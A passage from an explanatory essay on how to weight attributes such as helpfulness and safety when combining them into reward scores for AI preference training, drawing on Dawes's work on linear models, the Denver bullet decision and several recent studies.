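| What people predicted | People | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric diagnosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
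| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of students by their teachers | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values the experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

For preference labelling, this suggests asking people narrow questions and combining their answers with a formula. But all the studies in the table had an outcome to check the predictions against. A coding answer may have a similar outcome, since it either works or doesn't. No such outcome shows how much danger a helpful answer can justify, so a formula can apply that value judgment consistently but can't make it more accurate.

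Dawes also explains why the exact weights mattered so little. If X and Y are unrelated and have the same spread, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, so they rank things similarly. He adds that this depends on the attributes not being negatively correlated. By the same calculation, the correlation between the two sums falls to 0.50 if X and Y correlate at −0.5, and to zero if they correlate at −0.8. Designers can therefore set the weights on correctness and clarity loosely, since those tend to go together, but need to choose the weights on helpfulness and safety carefully for dangerous prompts, where the more helpful answer is often the less safe one.

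### Fixed weights and changing contexts

The main objection to a fixed formula is that, unlike people, it can't adjust its weights to the request. Dawes's argument also assumes that more of an attribute is always better, whatever the other attributes are. Technical detail violates this assumption because it helps an expert but may confuse a beginner.

A rule can take some context into account. Meta's does so crudely, using one formula for prompts tagged as risky and another for the rest. A gating network, a small neural network that chooses the weights for each prompt, is more flexible. In Li and colleagues' tests, it scored 86.0%, barely above the 85.5% for equal weights. They also object that it needs extra training data and makes the weights harder to interpret. Their tests covered only safety, so context might matter more across a wider range of requests.

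Developers can also leave the choice of weights until after training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves that when new weights change which response is best, a model trained closely on the old weights does worse than a system that applies the new weights when choosing among responses. If training with equal weights teaches a model to refuse the question about locked cars, a locksmith's business can't recover the instructions by changing the weights later. A system that generates all three responses and then scores them could serve both the business and the public, but it has to generate several responses to every request.

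### Who sets the weights and how to check them

In the systems described here, developers made the decisive choices. Meta chose the threshold of 0.15, Dai and colleagues chose the limit of −3, and OpenAI wrote the policy that defines a safe response. Franzone and colleagues acknowledge that their order of priority is one of several possible. An explicit rule at least lets outsiders object to a particular number.

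Dawes describes a case in which policymakers and experts divided the work. In 1974, the Denver police wanted to replace their bullets with hollow-point ones, and civil liberties groups objected. Both sides argued about particular bullets, so people responsible for policy were acting as amateur ballistics experts. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers which qualities mattered, and they named stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and avoiding harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on these qualities. The policymakers couldn't agree on how to weight the qualities, so the researchers suggested weighting them equally. The bullet chosen this way stopped attackers better and injured people less than the one then in use, and the city council accepted it.

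Labellers could rate each attribute, as the ballistics experts did, while people with the authority to set the weights chose them. But equal weights aren't necessarily neutral. In Denver, the ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so weighting the three attributes equally gave two-thirds of the weight to what was nearly a single quality.

Designers can find some mistakes in a rule by trying it on invented scores. *EvoIdeator* (2026) uses a checklist of nine criteria, five of them primary, to train a model that proposes scientific ideas. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of criteria it meets. This rule is meant to stop secondary criteria from diluting the primary ones. But with one point per criterion, an idea that meets all five primary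 criteria scores at most 5, while an idea that meets three primary and all four secondary criteria scores 7. Adding four points whenever an idea meets at least four primary criteria would fix this.

Designers can also test the weights by changing them slightly and seeing which winners change. In the car example, raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.55 to 0.57 makes instructions for theft win over a refusal. Designers who find such a case need a better reason for their choice of weight than that it is a round number.

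Researchers can then use an overall question to test the finished model. Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training, one with the new method and one with the older method based on refusals. Three to five people, who hadn't seen OpenAI's safety policy, compared each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new model's responses as safe and 87% of the older method's. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. They also favoured the new model when asked which response struck the right balance between helping and avoiding harm. The two methods used different example responses in training as well as different rewards, so the comparison tests the whole method. But it shows that people who had no part in writing the rule liked its results.

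Such a test should use data that was not used to set the weights. Li and colleagues point out that some developers have tuned the weights on the benchmark they later used for evaluation, so a high score may only show that the weights fit that benchmark.
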